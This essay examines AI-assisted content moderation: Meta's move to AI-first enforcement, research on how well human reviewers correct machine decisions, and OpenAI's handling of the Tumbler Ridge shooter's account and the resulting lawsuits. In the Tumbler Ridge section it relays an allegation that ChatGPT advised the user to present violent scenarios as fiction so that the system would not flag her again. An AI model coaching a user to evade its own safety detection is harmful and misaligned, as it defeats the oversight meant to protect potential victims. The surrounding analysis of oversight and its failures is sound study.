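In March 2026, Meta announced that it would deploy more advanced AI systems "over the next few years" (Meta, 2026). The systems would take on repetitive reviews of graphic content and areas such as scams and drug sales, where offenders keep changing their methods. People would keep a key role in reports to the police. Meta promised to switch to "AI-first enforcement" only when the new systems had consistently done better than its existing ones in all its tests. Before a model decides real cases, Meta compares the model's decisions with those of the company's most experienced reviewers.

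Meta gave early results to support the plan. One system stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught. Another found more than twice as much prohibited sexual solicitation as the review teams did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. User reports about impersonators fell by over 80% for the most impersonated celebrities. Meta did not say how many scam attempts got through or how many posts it tested, which makes these results harder to judge.

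Meta's example of a hijacked profile illustrates why software might do some review work better than a person. Someone logs in from a new place, changes the password and edits the profile. Each step looks harmless to a reviewer who sees it alone, but a model can consider all three together.

The change seems to have come faster than "the next few years" suggests. In June, the Financial Times reported that language models had already taken over half of human review requests at Meta. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* dates this to 2025, but ifeng's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026), which also relays the report, dates it to 2026. The ifeng article attributes the figures to people familiar with the matter, so they aren't official figures from Meta.

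Half of human review requests is also much less than half of all decisions, because older software already settled many cases without a person. If language models handled half of the requests on the invented network with the broad setting, 722,500 flags a day would still reach a person, and 2,007 reviewers could handle them. If the models handled 90%, roughly the reported target for some types of content, the network would need 402 reviewers.

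The Financial Times's sources expect the change to save Meta billions of dollars a year. Meta denies that cost is the reason and says it wants better enforcement. The change could do both. Suppose a language model gets one case in ten wrong, like the human reviewers above, but costs almost nothing to run. With the same costs for mistakes, the model would be worth using on every post scored between roughly 0.04 and 0.78, while human review was worth its cost only between 0.15 and 0.57. A second look by the model could therefore save posts that no person would have examined.

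That argument depends on the second review being independent of the first. If both models were trained on labels that mark victims' screenshots as hate speech, the language model will probably repeat the first model's mistake.

### Thirteen percent fewer mistakes

Meta's main evidence for the change is its claim of 13% fewer mistakes and 10% more violations caught. World Journal's *Meta加速AI取代人工審查 年省數十億美元抵銷龐大AI支出* reports that the tests behind this claim are preliminary and have taken place since March.

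By contrast, employees told the Guardian in November 2026 that the systems misunderstand context, especially in languages other than English, and often delete posts that should stay up. Some moderation teams had lost half or two thirds of their members. According to Știrile ProTV, one employee said Meta was letting go of both low-paid contractors and the full-time staff who dealt with more complex cases. If that's right, the company is losing some of the people who would review the hardest cases.

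Arab48's *موظفون في "ميتا" يحذّرون من توسّع حذف المحتوى السياسي بالذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026) adds that the systems are hard to understand even for people inside the company. One employee said that thousands of constantly changing factors affect how the systems rank and classify a post, which makes it very hard to find the reason for some decisions. An engineer might be unable to find out why Ivana's post never reached Joseph.

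Infobae points out that the published accounts of Meta's tests don't explain how the company ran them, what it counted as a mistake or which languages it included, and that nobody independent has verified the results. Each of these gaps could change what the 13% means.

Meta's two percentages could both be true of a system that wrongly removes more posts than before, but only if "mistakes" includes missed violations. Suppose that, with people deciding, the invented network misses 150,000 violations and wrongly removes 99,500 posts a day, which makes 249,500 mistakes. A new system catches 10% more violations, 385,000 instead of 350,000, and so misses 115,000. If it makes 13% fewer mistakes in total, it makes 217,065, and 102,065 of those are wrongful removals, 2,565 more a day than before.

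An average can also hide languages in which results got worse. Suppose reviewers get 10 cases in 100 wrong in every language. A new system gets 8 in 100 wrong in English, which accounts for nine tenths of the cases, and 15 in 100 wrong in Amharic, which accounts for the rest. Overall, the system makes 8.7 mistakes per 100 cases, 13% fewer than the reviewers, but in Amharic it makes 50% more than they did. Meta's average and its employees' complaints could therefore both be accurate.

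It also matters which people the model was compared with. Beating Meta's most experienced reviewers would be impressive, but beating contractors who had a minute per case might mainly show that the contractors needed more time. Meta may also have changed models since the tests. The Decoder reports that the company had used Google's Gemini for moderation and recently told staff to switch to its own Muse Spark, and a good result for one model is weak evidence about the other.

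The employees' accounts also have limits. The employees spoke anonymously, have seen colleagues lose their jobs, and are more likely to hear about failures than about the millions of decisions that went well. Repro Uncensored, a group that monitors digital censorship, has a rough count of incidents. Infobae reports that the group recorded 514 on Meta's platforms in the first half of 2026, compared with 210 in all of 2025. (Arab48 gives 657 for 2026, which according to Infobae is the total for all platforms.) The increase may partly reflect more people reporting to the group. The count also doesn't show that AI caused the removals or that they were wrong, and Meta says that most of those in Brazil followed court orders or election rules.

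Some employees told the Financial Times that Meta lacked adequate ways to measure how well the models perform, a claim that heise online says Meta rejects. The company could settle much of this dispute by publishing the tests. Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, who chair the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, had already asked for that in March in *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*. They see promise in the new systems, including for languages that moderation has served badly. But they want Meta to share results showing how the models perform in different cultures and conflict zones, where an average would be of little use.

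### Who reads the small languages

Meta says its newer systems work in the languages of 98% of people online, while its earlier ones covered around 80 languages. If six billion people are online, the other 2% is 120 million people. For everyone else, the figure means only that the systems can process their language. It doesn't measure how often the systems mistake a joke in that language for a threat.

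The appeal of software is still easy to understand. Suppose a small language accounts for one in every 5,000 flags on the invented network. That makes 289 cases a day under the broad setting, fewer than one reviewer can handle. But threats also arrive at night, so the network needs someone available around the clock. With six-hour shifts, that takes four people a day, or six on the payroll if each works five days a week. They would be idle most of the time. A manager who compares cost per case will see replacing them with software as an obvious saving, even though the model probably has the fewest examples to learn from in such a language.

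The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to report how they use automated moderation, including indicators of its accuracy and possible rate of error. The largest platforms must also report how many people moderate content in each official language of the member states. The EU transparency report from Snapchat's maker, Snap, *Den Europæiske Union DSA-gennemsigtighedsrapport* (2026), has separate tables for automated tools and staff.

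Such tables help outsiders only if outsiders can tell which service the figures describe. In its report on Facebook for the first half of 2025, Meta (2025) notes that it could not always separate Facebook's data from that of its other services. A reviewer who reads Slovak for both Facebook and Instagram, for example, may be hard to assign to either, and counting her under both would overstate the total number of reviewers. Platforms also have to count reviewers by language only for the official languages of EU countries, so a platform can comply in full without revealing whether it employs anyone who reads Amharic.

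## How well reviewers correct the machine

Suppose Ivana's network does employ someone who reads Amharic, and the software sends this reviewer a post that the model has scored as a probable threat. The reviewer can correct the model if it is wrong, but she may also overrule it when it is right. Her work reduces the number of mistakes only if she corrects more than she adds.

### When review reduces error

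Let *e* be the machine's error rate, *k* the share of its errors that the reviewer catches, and *s* the share of its correct decisions that she spoils. Two kinds of mistakes remain after her review, the machine errors she missed and the correct decisions she spoiled:

error rate after review = *e*(1 − *k*) + (1 − *e*)*s*

Suppose a reviewer corrects half of the machine's errors and wrongly overturns 3% of its correct decisions. If the machine gets 20 cases in 100 wrong, she corrects 10 of them and wrongly overturns 2.4 of the other 80, which leaves an error rate of 12.4%. If a better machine gets only 5 in 100 wrong, she corrects 2.5 and wrongly overturns 2.85, so the error rate rises from 5% to 5.35%.

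With these values of *k* and *s*, review helps only if the machine's error rate is above about 5.7%. If the machine's error rate is 1%, reviewing everything would raise it to almost 3.5%. To avoid raising it, the reviewer would have to spoil fewer than about one in 200 correct decisions. Her skill is the same, but there are fewer errors for her to catch and more correct decisions for her to spoil. If Meta is right that its newer systems make fewer mistakes than people, having someone check every decision could increase the total number of mistakes.

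Review looks more useful for the cases that a network sends to people. If the scores are calibrated, 17% of posts that score 0.83 are innocent, so software that deleted them all would be wrong that often. The same reviewer would reduce the error rate to 11%.

The formula also counts every mistake equally. Suppose the machine makes 500 errors in 10,000 decisions, and 20 of them are serious, such as death threats it left online. The reviewer corrects 250 errors, including 15 of the serious ones, but changes 285 correct decisions to wrong ones, so the number of mistakes rises to 535. If a serious error does as much harm as 50 slight ones, and the errors she introduces are all slight, the total harm still falls from 1,480 units to 780.

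A lower average error rate is a weak reason to remove the human reviewer. The better model may miss a threat that only a local would recognise, and one such miss can matter more than dozens of wrongly deleted jokes. But this argument assumes that people are good at catching serious errors.

### What experiments have found

In one experiment, people were slightly worse at catching large errors than small ones. Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, asked 292 people, mostly students in Zurich, to predict how American pupils had ranked in a national maths test. Each participant got a recommendation from either a statistical model or another person. Those who had to accept it were off by 17.4 percentiles on average, and those who could adjust it were off by 18.0. The second group adjusted 64% of the recommendations with smaller errors but 60% of those that were off by 26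 percentiles or more, and they made smaller changes to the latter.

The participants saw the same nine facts about each pupil that the model used. A large error probably meant that the pupil was unlike others with her profile, and the participants could not tell that from the screen. Joseph is in a similar position when he and the model have the same screenshot and no information about who Ivana is.

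*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) draws on much more evidence, pooling 370 results from 106 experiments. In nearly all the systems tested, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two working alone. This shortfall was 0.23 standard deviations, which statisticians consider small.

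The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. Combining the two improved on people's results by 0.46 standard deviations when people were better, but worsened the AI's results by 0.54 when the AI was better.

In one of these studies, the AI was right 73% of the time at two tasks, but working with people improved on that at only one of them. People alone recognised fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, and people with the AI reached 69%, so in every 100 reviews they introduced four more errors than they corrected. Spotting fake reviews is a moderation task, and here a marketplace would have done better to leave it to the software. At identifying birds, people alone reached 81% and people with the AI 90%, so they corrected 17 more errors per 100 than they introduced. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at telling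 when to trust the machine.

The experiments in that analysis mostly used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found the same pattern in 420 papers on generative AI. Among the 171 results that also measured the AI alone, people working with AI performed 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the figures, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some of the figures may be wrong. The results also varied widely between experiments, so the average is a poor guide to any particular job.

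In that update, combinations did better when people and AI divided the work. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tried one such division at Google DeepMind. They had an AI model and 475 paid raters judge the accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini. The model was right 87.7% of the time and individual raters 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where the model was least confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the raters' majority vote. When the raters decided those sentences without seeing the model's answer and the model decided the rest, overall accuracy rose to 89.3%.

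This worked because the model's confidence was fairly well calibrated, so the software could find the sentences on which it needed help.

### Why reviewers miss mistakes

Automation bias is the tendency to defer to a machine even when other evidence contradicts it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it leads people to overlook problems that a system hasn't flagged and to act on its wrong advice. Joseph might miss a threat because the software highlighted nothing, or remove Ivana's post because it highlighted the slur.

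In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) measured separately how often reviewers missed errors and how often they rejected correct answers. They asked 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. The researchers had planted the errors by hand. The workers caught 82% of typing errors and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required understanding a rule. One correct figure looked wrong to anyone who didn't know a technical distinction, and 79% of the workers rejected it.

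A reviewer's *k* and *s* therefore vary with the kind of case. Joseph may catch almost every case in which the model misread a word but miss most posts like Ivana's, because those require him to remember the exception for quoted slurs.

In the same experiment, workers who distrusted AI were more accurate than those who liked it. They rejected more correct figures but also caught more errors. Hiring suspicious moderators for that reason would be risky. Distrust helped in the experiment because four of the seven figures that counted towards the results were wrong. On a network where the software gets one case in twenty wrong, the same distrust could cause more errors than it corrected.

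A machine's score can also anchor a reviewer, meaning that the first number she sees pulls her later judgment towards it. A judge who sees a high risk score may pay more attention to facts that fit it. In two experiments reported in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), participants judged defendants with support from a supposed AI system, and incorrect support distorted their judgments. If Joseph sees 0.83 before he reads Ivana's caption, he may start looking for hatred in it.

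But the machine's suggestions can also reduce a reviewer's own prejudices, which she would keep if she resisted every suggestion. In *Power Echoes* (2026), 50 people moderated online conflicts between a powerful party and a weaker one. AI suggestions reduced most of their biases in favour of the powerful party but strengthened a few.

People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) reanalysed an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells as cancerous or harmless. When one image in ten showed a cancerous cell, the students missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells, although they knew the proportion in advance.

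A majority vote of seven students missed more cancerous cells than the average student did. If each of three people independently recognises a cancerous cell with probability *p*, at least two of them recognise it with probability *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*), which is lower than *p* whenever *p* is below one half. A network that asks three moderators to vote on rare violations could have the same problem, and the people running it might mistake the moderators' agreement for accuracy.

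If rarity makes machine errors easier to miss, as it does with cells, *k* will fall as models improve. But people who expect to find little also raise fewer false alarms, so *s* may fall too. Suppose the machine's error rate is 5%, *k* drops from 50% to 30% and *s* from 3% to 1%. Review then leaves an error rate of 4.45%, lower than the 5.35% in the first example. The reviewer looks more useful on average because she changes fewer of the machine's outputs, although she now misses 70% of its errors.

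An obvious failure may make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), participants checked an AI agent's work, which sometimes contained a hidden defect. Right after a visible failure, they resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects. When one correct task came in between, they resolved 1 of 11. These samples are too small to settle much. Participants who missed a defect were often highly confident, so a network can't rely on reviewers to notice when their attention has slipped.

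### The four conditions in a moderator's day

Critics such as Ben Green doubt that people can do the job that oversight policies give them. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, ask what a person would need to do it. They start from the idea that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk, and they use it to define the four conditions mentioned earlier:

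- **Power to intervene:** she can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects.
- **Understanding:** she knows enough about the situation to recognise a risk and what would reduce it.
- **Self-control:** she can decide on any of the available actions and carry it out.
- **Fitting intentions:** she wants to do the job properly.

Joseph can save any post in his queue. In his first hour at work, he sees five screenshots of abuse that the victims published themselves, and he suspects that the model gets all such posts wrong. He can correct these five, but he can't change the model. Sterz and colleagues say that the power a person needs depends on the system, and that overriding a result and passing the problem on to the provider may sometimes be enough. A "report a pattern" button would help Joseph if someone read the reports. Otherwise, it would be what Sterz and colleagues call a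 pseudo-option, one that only seems to make a difference.

A reviewer who gets a post in a dialect he half understands needs to understand only enough to tell whether it is a threat. Training, subject knowledge and a screen that shows the conversation around the post would help.

By four o'clock Joseph has judged about 170 posts. He has the same buttons and knows the same rules as before, but he reads one caption twice without taking it in. Sterz and colleagues count exhaustion as a threat to both self-control and understanding. They consider oversight ineffective if the job is so dull that a normal person can't keep their mind from wandering, however conscientious they are. Their argument is conceptual, so a manager can't use it to work out how many posts Joseph can judge before he needs a break.

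Just before Joseph leaves, he disagrees with the model about a post. The network makes reviewers write a report whenever they overrule it, and his supervisor counts how many cases he closes. Sterz and colleagues note that having to justify decisions can make people more attentive, but can stop them from overruling a system when they have no good explanation ready. Joseph may still want to protect users, but he also wants to keep his job, and clicking "agree" is the safer way to do that.

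*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* suggests that satisfying work could make fitting intentions more likely, though designers can't prevent bad ones. That seems right, but a pleasant interface will do little for Joseph if his pay depends on speed.

Each condition comes in degrees, and Sterz and colleagues don't say how much of each is enough. They also argue that the first three together are sufficient for moral responsibility. On their account, the changes that would make Joseph better at overseeing the machine would also make him more responsible for its mistakes.

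### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy for anchoring is to let the reviewer judge first. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, tested this with a search task based on mammograms. When people searched an image before seeing the computer's marks, they missed fewer cancers than when the marks appeared from the start, and they raised no more false alarms. Letting people choose whether to see the marks worked less well because few people used them.

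Joseph's screen could hide the score and the red highlighting until he had clicked. If he then disagreed with the model in one case in five and spent another 30 seconds on each of those, the network would lose 20 minutes of his day, plus any time the highlighting had saved him. Sterz and colleagues add that people are less willing to accept a system that makes them think for themselves first.

Another remedy is to show reviewers the machine's evidence without its verdict. In further experiments on sentences their model was unsure about, Jain and colleagues gave some raters only search results and quotations from websites. These raters were right 73.3% of the time, compared with 69.3% for raters without help. They were right about 64.0% of the sentences the model got wrong, and wrong about 20.7% of those it got right. The model was wrong about 39.5% of all these sentences, so the formula gives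 an error rate of 26.7% after review, which matches the raters' accuracy.

The model's error rate over all 1,918 sentences was 12.3%. Routing matters because having raters with the same *k* and *s* review every sentence would have raised that rate to about 22.6%.

Raters who also saw the model's reasoning and verdict were very accurate when the model was right, but less accurate than unaided raters when it was wrong. Overall, their accuracy did not improve significantly. Showing only the evidence helped at first, but once the raters had more practice, their unaided accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7% and the evidence no longer made a significant difference. Showing them the reasoning, verdict and confidence now lowered their accuracy on the difficult sentences. A network that tested such a tool on new moderators could therefore end up making experienced ones less accurate.

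A machine could also present arguments for both sides. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026), a study of 450 people reporting illegal content, found that when the AI was wrong, an assistant that gave arguments for and against worked better than one that gave a single suggestion. Jain and colleagues' raters didn't over-rely on a similar debate, but they didn't benefit from it either, and may have ignored it. Two arguments also take longer to read than one, which matters to someone who has 2.4 minutes per post.

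A network could keep reviewers alert when errors are rare by planting cases with known answers. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked 102 students to look for a letter T among Ls. Only one real screen in ten contained a T. When the researchers added 50 screens with known answers and feedback to 250 real ones, the students found more of the real Ts, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%. They also took about 8% longer to decide that a screen contained no T.

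At the same proportion, 33 of Joseph's 200 daily cases would be tests, and 33 real ones would have to wait or go to someone else. The planted cases would also need constant updating. When students searched for two different letters, the benefit depended on how often each letter appeared in the planted screens. If the planted cases contained only last year's slurs, Joseph would probably learn to find those rather than newer ones.

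Other results are less encouraging. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven earlier attempts to help people find more of the rare targets. Only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, but they also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting known cases was no better than having two people examine each image. Two full reviews per post would halve the number of posts Ivana's network could handle.

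Epping and colleagues tested a variation that took less work, on a platform where people label medical images for contests. The platform already mixed in images with known answers, so the researchers only changed how many of these showed cancerous cells. When half of them showed cancerous cells, instead of one in five, people missed fewer cancerous cells among the other images. The researchers also asked for probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers. If reviewers say "30%" about images that turn out to be cancerous half the time, software can correct their later estimates upwards. A network could do the same with moderators if people could agree on the right answers for its test cases.

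Money and extra duties had less effect in Beck and colleagues' experiment. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of workers made no meaningful difference. Some workers had to enter the right figure whenever they rejected one, which made them reject fewer figures. They missed more errors but wrongly changed fewer correct figures, so their accuracy didn't fall. Requiring Joseph to explain every correction might have the same effect, and a manager who looked only at his accuracy wouldn't notice.

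### From the laboratory to the queue

Most of these participants were students or online workers with no stake in the result. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) suggests that this affects automation bias. Nine of the experiments it covers found the bias and four did not. All four had experts do a task from their own field, and the three similar experiments among the nine found much weaker evidence of it. Five of the nine used workers from Amazon's online job marketplace, who earn more by finishing quickly.

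Moderators resemble both groups. Joseph knows the rules far better than a student would, but he also works under time pressure. His expertise may protect him from automation bias when he reviews an ordinary insult, but it may help little after seven hours of reviewing posts.

Expertise protects people less well against missing rare targets. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* reports that professional mammogram readers missed cancers when 1% of cases contained one, but found the same cancers when half did. Low motivation is unlikely to explain this, because the readers believed the rare cancers belonged to real patients. Other studies have found the same effect in airport security officers. The size of the effect may differ for moderators, who look for meaning as well as shapes, but there is little reason to expect training alone to remove it.

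Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024) tested real moderators in *Explainability and Hate Speech*, and they note that few published studies do this. Structured explanations of why a post might be hate speech made the moderators 7.4% faster, while general explanations had no effect on speed and were often ignored. For Joseph, 7.4% would save about 35 minutes a day. He could use that time to judge posts before seeing the score, or the network could assign him 16 more posts.

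A network can also measure *k* and *s* in its own queue by having a careful panel re-examine a random sample of cases. If the machine gets 5% wrong, 1,000 cases contain about 50 of its errors. A reviewer who caught 25 of them would have an estimated *k* of 50%, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. If the machine's error rate fell to 1%, the same sample would contain only about ten errors, and the network would need around 5,000 cases to estimate *k* as precisely. At ten minutes per case, that would take one person more than 830 hours, and the network would still learn little about rare mistakes such as the one in Ivana's case.

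## When a reviewer's finding may go to the police

Ivana's network can restore her post after four days, but other mistakes are harder to undo. Chatbot users sometimes describe a shooting, and a reviewer at the company that runs the chatbot has to judge whether it is a story, a fantasy or a plan. Reporting a novelist to the police may bring armed officers to the novelist's door, but people may die if the reviewer dismisses a real plan as fiction.

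### Between the flag and the police

In *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, describes how it handles such conversations. When software flags an account, a trained reviewer reads the messages in context and looks for patterns in the user's behaviour. The reviewer can dismiss the case, escalate it, or find a violation, which may lead OpenAI to close the account. Cases with signs of serious real-world harm get a longer investigation with structured criteria. OpenAI says it notifies the police when conversations show "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

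Each part of this process lacks information or abilities that another part has. The software can scan every conversation but may misjudge what a user intends. The reviewer can read the conversation but can't check whether the user owns a gun. The manager who rules on her recommendation may have read only her summary. The police can question the user at home, but they won't know about the conversation unless someone tells them.

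American law requires companies to report child sexual abuse material once they know about it. The reports go to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which OpenAI says reviews them and sends them to the police. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 such reports in the first half of 2026, about 700 a day, though several can concern the same user. In June 2025, neither the United States nor Canada had a comparable general rule for threats of violence, so OpenAI wrote its own standard.

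### Tumbler Ridge

That month, OpenAI's software flagged the account of Jesse Van Rootselaar of Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Over several days, she had described scenarios involving gun violence, according to the Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026). About a dozen employees debated what to do, and some urged the company's leaders to alert the Canadian police. The leaders decided against it, and OpenAI closed the account.

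After OpenAI banned her first account, Van Rootselaar opened a second. OpenAI has a system for recognising banned users who return, but it didn't find the second account until the police had named her publicly. Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret* relays a report in the magazine Mother Jones that OpenAI had banned the first account over talk of attacking a famous shopping mall, and that on the second, ChatGPT allegedly advised her to present violent scenarios as fiction so that the system would not flag her again.

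On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, then 18, killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then went to the local secondary school, where she killed five students and an educational assistant before killing herself. About two dozen other people were injured. OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) only after the shooting, as the force confirmed in MCAC's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026).

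Local police had already visited her home several times over mental-health concerns and had temporarily removed guns from it. OpenAI's reviewers knew about the conversations, which the police did not, but they probably didn't know about the guns.

Sixteen days after the shooting, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, Ann O'Leary, wrote to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon. O'Leary (2026) says the company found no "credible and imminent planning" in June that met its threshold for a referral. She says the company has since made its criteria more flexible, because a user who plans violence may not tell a chatbot the target, means and timing, and that it would report the same account under the new criteria. She also promised a direct line to the Canadian police, better detection of returning users and regular checks of the thresholds at which software flags possible violence.

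In a letter to the town in April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement" to the account. The local news site Tumbler RidgeLines (2026) published the letter.

### What OpenAI accepts and what the plaintiffs allege

Both sides agree that software flagged the account, that people reviewed it and that the company considered calling the police. They disagree about most of what happened between the review and the decision.

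| | OpenAI's account | The plaintiffs' allegations |
|---|---|---|
| How serious the case looked in June | It broke the rules on violence but fell below the standard for a referral. | The safety team found a credible threat to real people and recommended a referral. |
| Who made the decision | Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs, had no part in it. | Lehane or someone under him overruled the safety team, and Altman approved. |
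| What the decision rested on | The company applied its standard, and public relations played no part. | The company was protecting its image. |

The claims about Lehane come from 30 lawsuits that teachers, students and a principal filed on 2 September. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) quotes one of them, which makes the claim "on information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for something their clients believe but don't know first-hand. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that it was "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the original decision or that the investigators report to him. They report to Kwon, as does the legal department.

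Kwon's reply therefore disputes who overruled the reviewers and why. In the remarks that Bond quotes, he doesn't deny that someone overruled them or say who made the decision.

Accounts also differ on how many employees wanted to call the police. The Wall Street Journal reported that about a dozen debated it and some favoured a call. Plaintiffs in a March lawsuit, described by Medicine Hat News (2026), say that about 12 employees saw an imminent risk, recommended calling the police and were refused. According to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026), plaintiffs now say that two employees reviewed the account and recommended a referral. These accounts may describe different stages of the same discussion, but a recommendation from twelve employees would be much stronger evidence than a debate among them.

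The word "imminent" may matter more than these numbers. According to the September lawsuits, the safety team found a *credible* threat, but OpenAI's standard required a risk that was both credible and *imminent*. If a user writes that she wants to shoot people at a particular mall but gives no date, a reviewer could find the threat credible and recommend calling the police. The reviewer's manager could accept the whole assessment and still decide that the case falls short of the standard. If that happened in June, they disagreed about the standard rather than the assessment. The March lawsuit does use the word "imminent", and if its account is right, the refusal is much harder to defend.

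### Where the lawsuits stand

Seven lawsuits from April and the 30 from September are now in a group of 41 before Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley in California. British Columbia and the local school district are also suing to make OpenAI pay for the emergency response and a new school, and make ChatGPT safer, according to Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*. Premier David Eby blamed OpenAI for the September lawsuits, saying it had walked away from mediation (The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026)).

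OpenAI asked the court in September to let a British Columbia court hear the case, and in November to dismiss all 41 lawsuits. Its lawyers argue that the US Constitution's protection of free speech covers conversations with chatbots, and that OpenAI had no duty to alert the police. They also say ChatGPT is an online service that keeps changing, so the law on defective products doesn't apply to it.

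CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that on 3 December Corley refused to keep the chat logs secret and allowed only narrow redactions, for instance of advice on making weapons. The court was due to unseal the logs on 8 December and to hear arguments about moving the case to Canada on 17 December. As of early December, Corley had not decided whether OpenAI had a duty to call the police, so Altman had apologized without any finding of liability.

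### The father who photographed his son

A case that Kashmir Hill described in The New York Times in 2022 suggests that reporting a user is less safe than it may seem after Tumbler Ridge. In February 2021, a father in San Francisco, whom she called Mark, noticed that his toddler's penis was swollen. A nurse asked for photos before a video appointment. Mark took them with his phone, which copied them to Google's servers. A doctor diagnosed an infection and prescribed antibiotics.

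Two days after taking the photos, Mark lost his Google account because Google's software had flagged them as possible child sexual abuse material. The company also reported him. The account held his emails, contacts and years of family pictures, and he lost his phone number too because Google ran his phone service.

Human review did not prevent the error. Google told Hill that its reviewers had seen no rash or redness in the photos. The case would have looked very different to a reviewer who had read the nurse's request. Mark explained all this in an appeal, but Google rejected it.

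The San Francisco police obtained warrants for everything in Mark's Google account, including his searches, messages and location history. A detective tried to reach Mark, but the phone number and email address no longer worked. The detective concluded that no crime had occurred. Google still refused to restore the account after the police cleared Mark. It also pointed to an older video of a young child in bed with an unclothed woman, which Mark took to be an innocent family moment.

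Mark's case shows that a report can do harm even when the police reach the right conclusion. They read his private messages before finding him innocent, and Google didn't have to accept their finding. A man with a criminal record or a custody dispute might have fared worse.

### Why it matters that a person looked

Whether anyone at the company has opened a file can affect whether American police need a warrant to examine it. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution restricts searches by the government but not by private companies acting on their own. If a private person has already examined something, police can generally examine it too without a warrant, as long as they go no further than that person did.

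Often no employee looks at a file before the company reports it. Software compares the file's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images. In *United States v. Wilson*, Google's software had matched four email attachments this way, and the company reported them without anyone opening them. An officer then opened them without a warrant. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court for the western states, ruled this an unlawful search because the officer learned more from the images than Google had learned from the match. Someone at Google had once viewed matching images, but the court said that didn't count as viewing Wilson's files.

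The Second Circuit, which includes New York, agreed in *United States v. Maher* in 2024 that police needed a warrant to open such a file. It still allowed the evidence because the officers had acted in good faith. Two other appeals courts had earlier accepted such searches, reasoning that a match already makes the file's contents practically certain.

A reviewer who opens a photo may save an innocent user from a report, as Google's reviewers could have saved Mark. But if she agrees with the software, her review may also allow the police to view the photo without first getting a warrant from a judge. If nobody at the company opens the photo, no reviewer can catch the software's mistake, but the police need a warrant to view it, at least where *Wilson* and *Maher* apply. A reliable match will usually persuade a judge anyway, so the requirement may delay the police but will rarely make them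 lose the case.

These rulings concern images that software has matched to known files. A threat in a conversation is usually new text, and its meaning depends on context. If a language model reads the conversation, writes a summary and sends it to the police with no person involved, courts may have to decide whether the model's reading counts as a person having looked at the conversation.

### Should companies have a duty to warn?

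In Tumbler Ridge, a widower named Mark Stacey bases his argument on the duties of psychotherapists. California's best-known case on the subject began in 1969, when a man told his psychologist at the University of California that he intended to kill a woman, Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who questioned the man and let him go. The psychologist's superior then ordered no further action to detain him. No one warned Tarasoff, and the man killed her. In 1976 the state's Supreme Court ruled that a therapist whose patient seriously threatens someone must take reasonable care to protect that person.

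OpenAI has responded to lawsuits over a Canadian shooting by saying that neither the company nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits*). It also denies a duty to warn in a lawsuit over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, and says it could not have known what the attacker planned (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

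In CityNews' *Expert warns of incorrect flagging amid OpenAI standard review* (2026), the computer scientist Kevin Leyton-Brown says that a psychiatrist forms an opinion about what a patient is saying, whereas an AI system merely has the conversation. This is a good reason not to treat ChatGPT as a therapist, but a weaker reason to excuse OpenAI once a trained reviewer has read the conversation and formed an opinion. Still, the reviewer has never met the user, so she is more likely to be wrong than a therapist, who knows her patient and can ask further questions.

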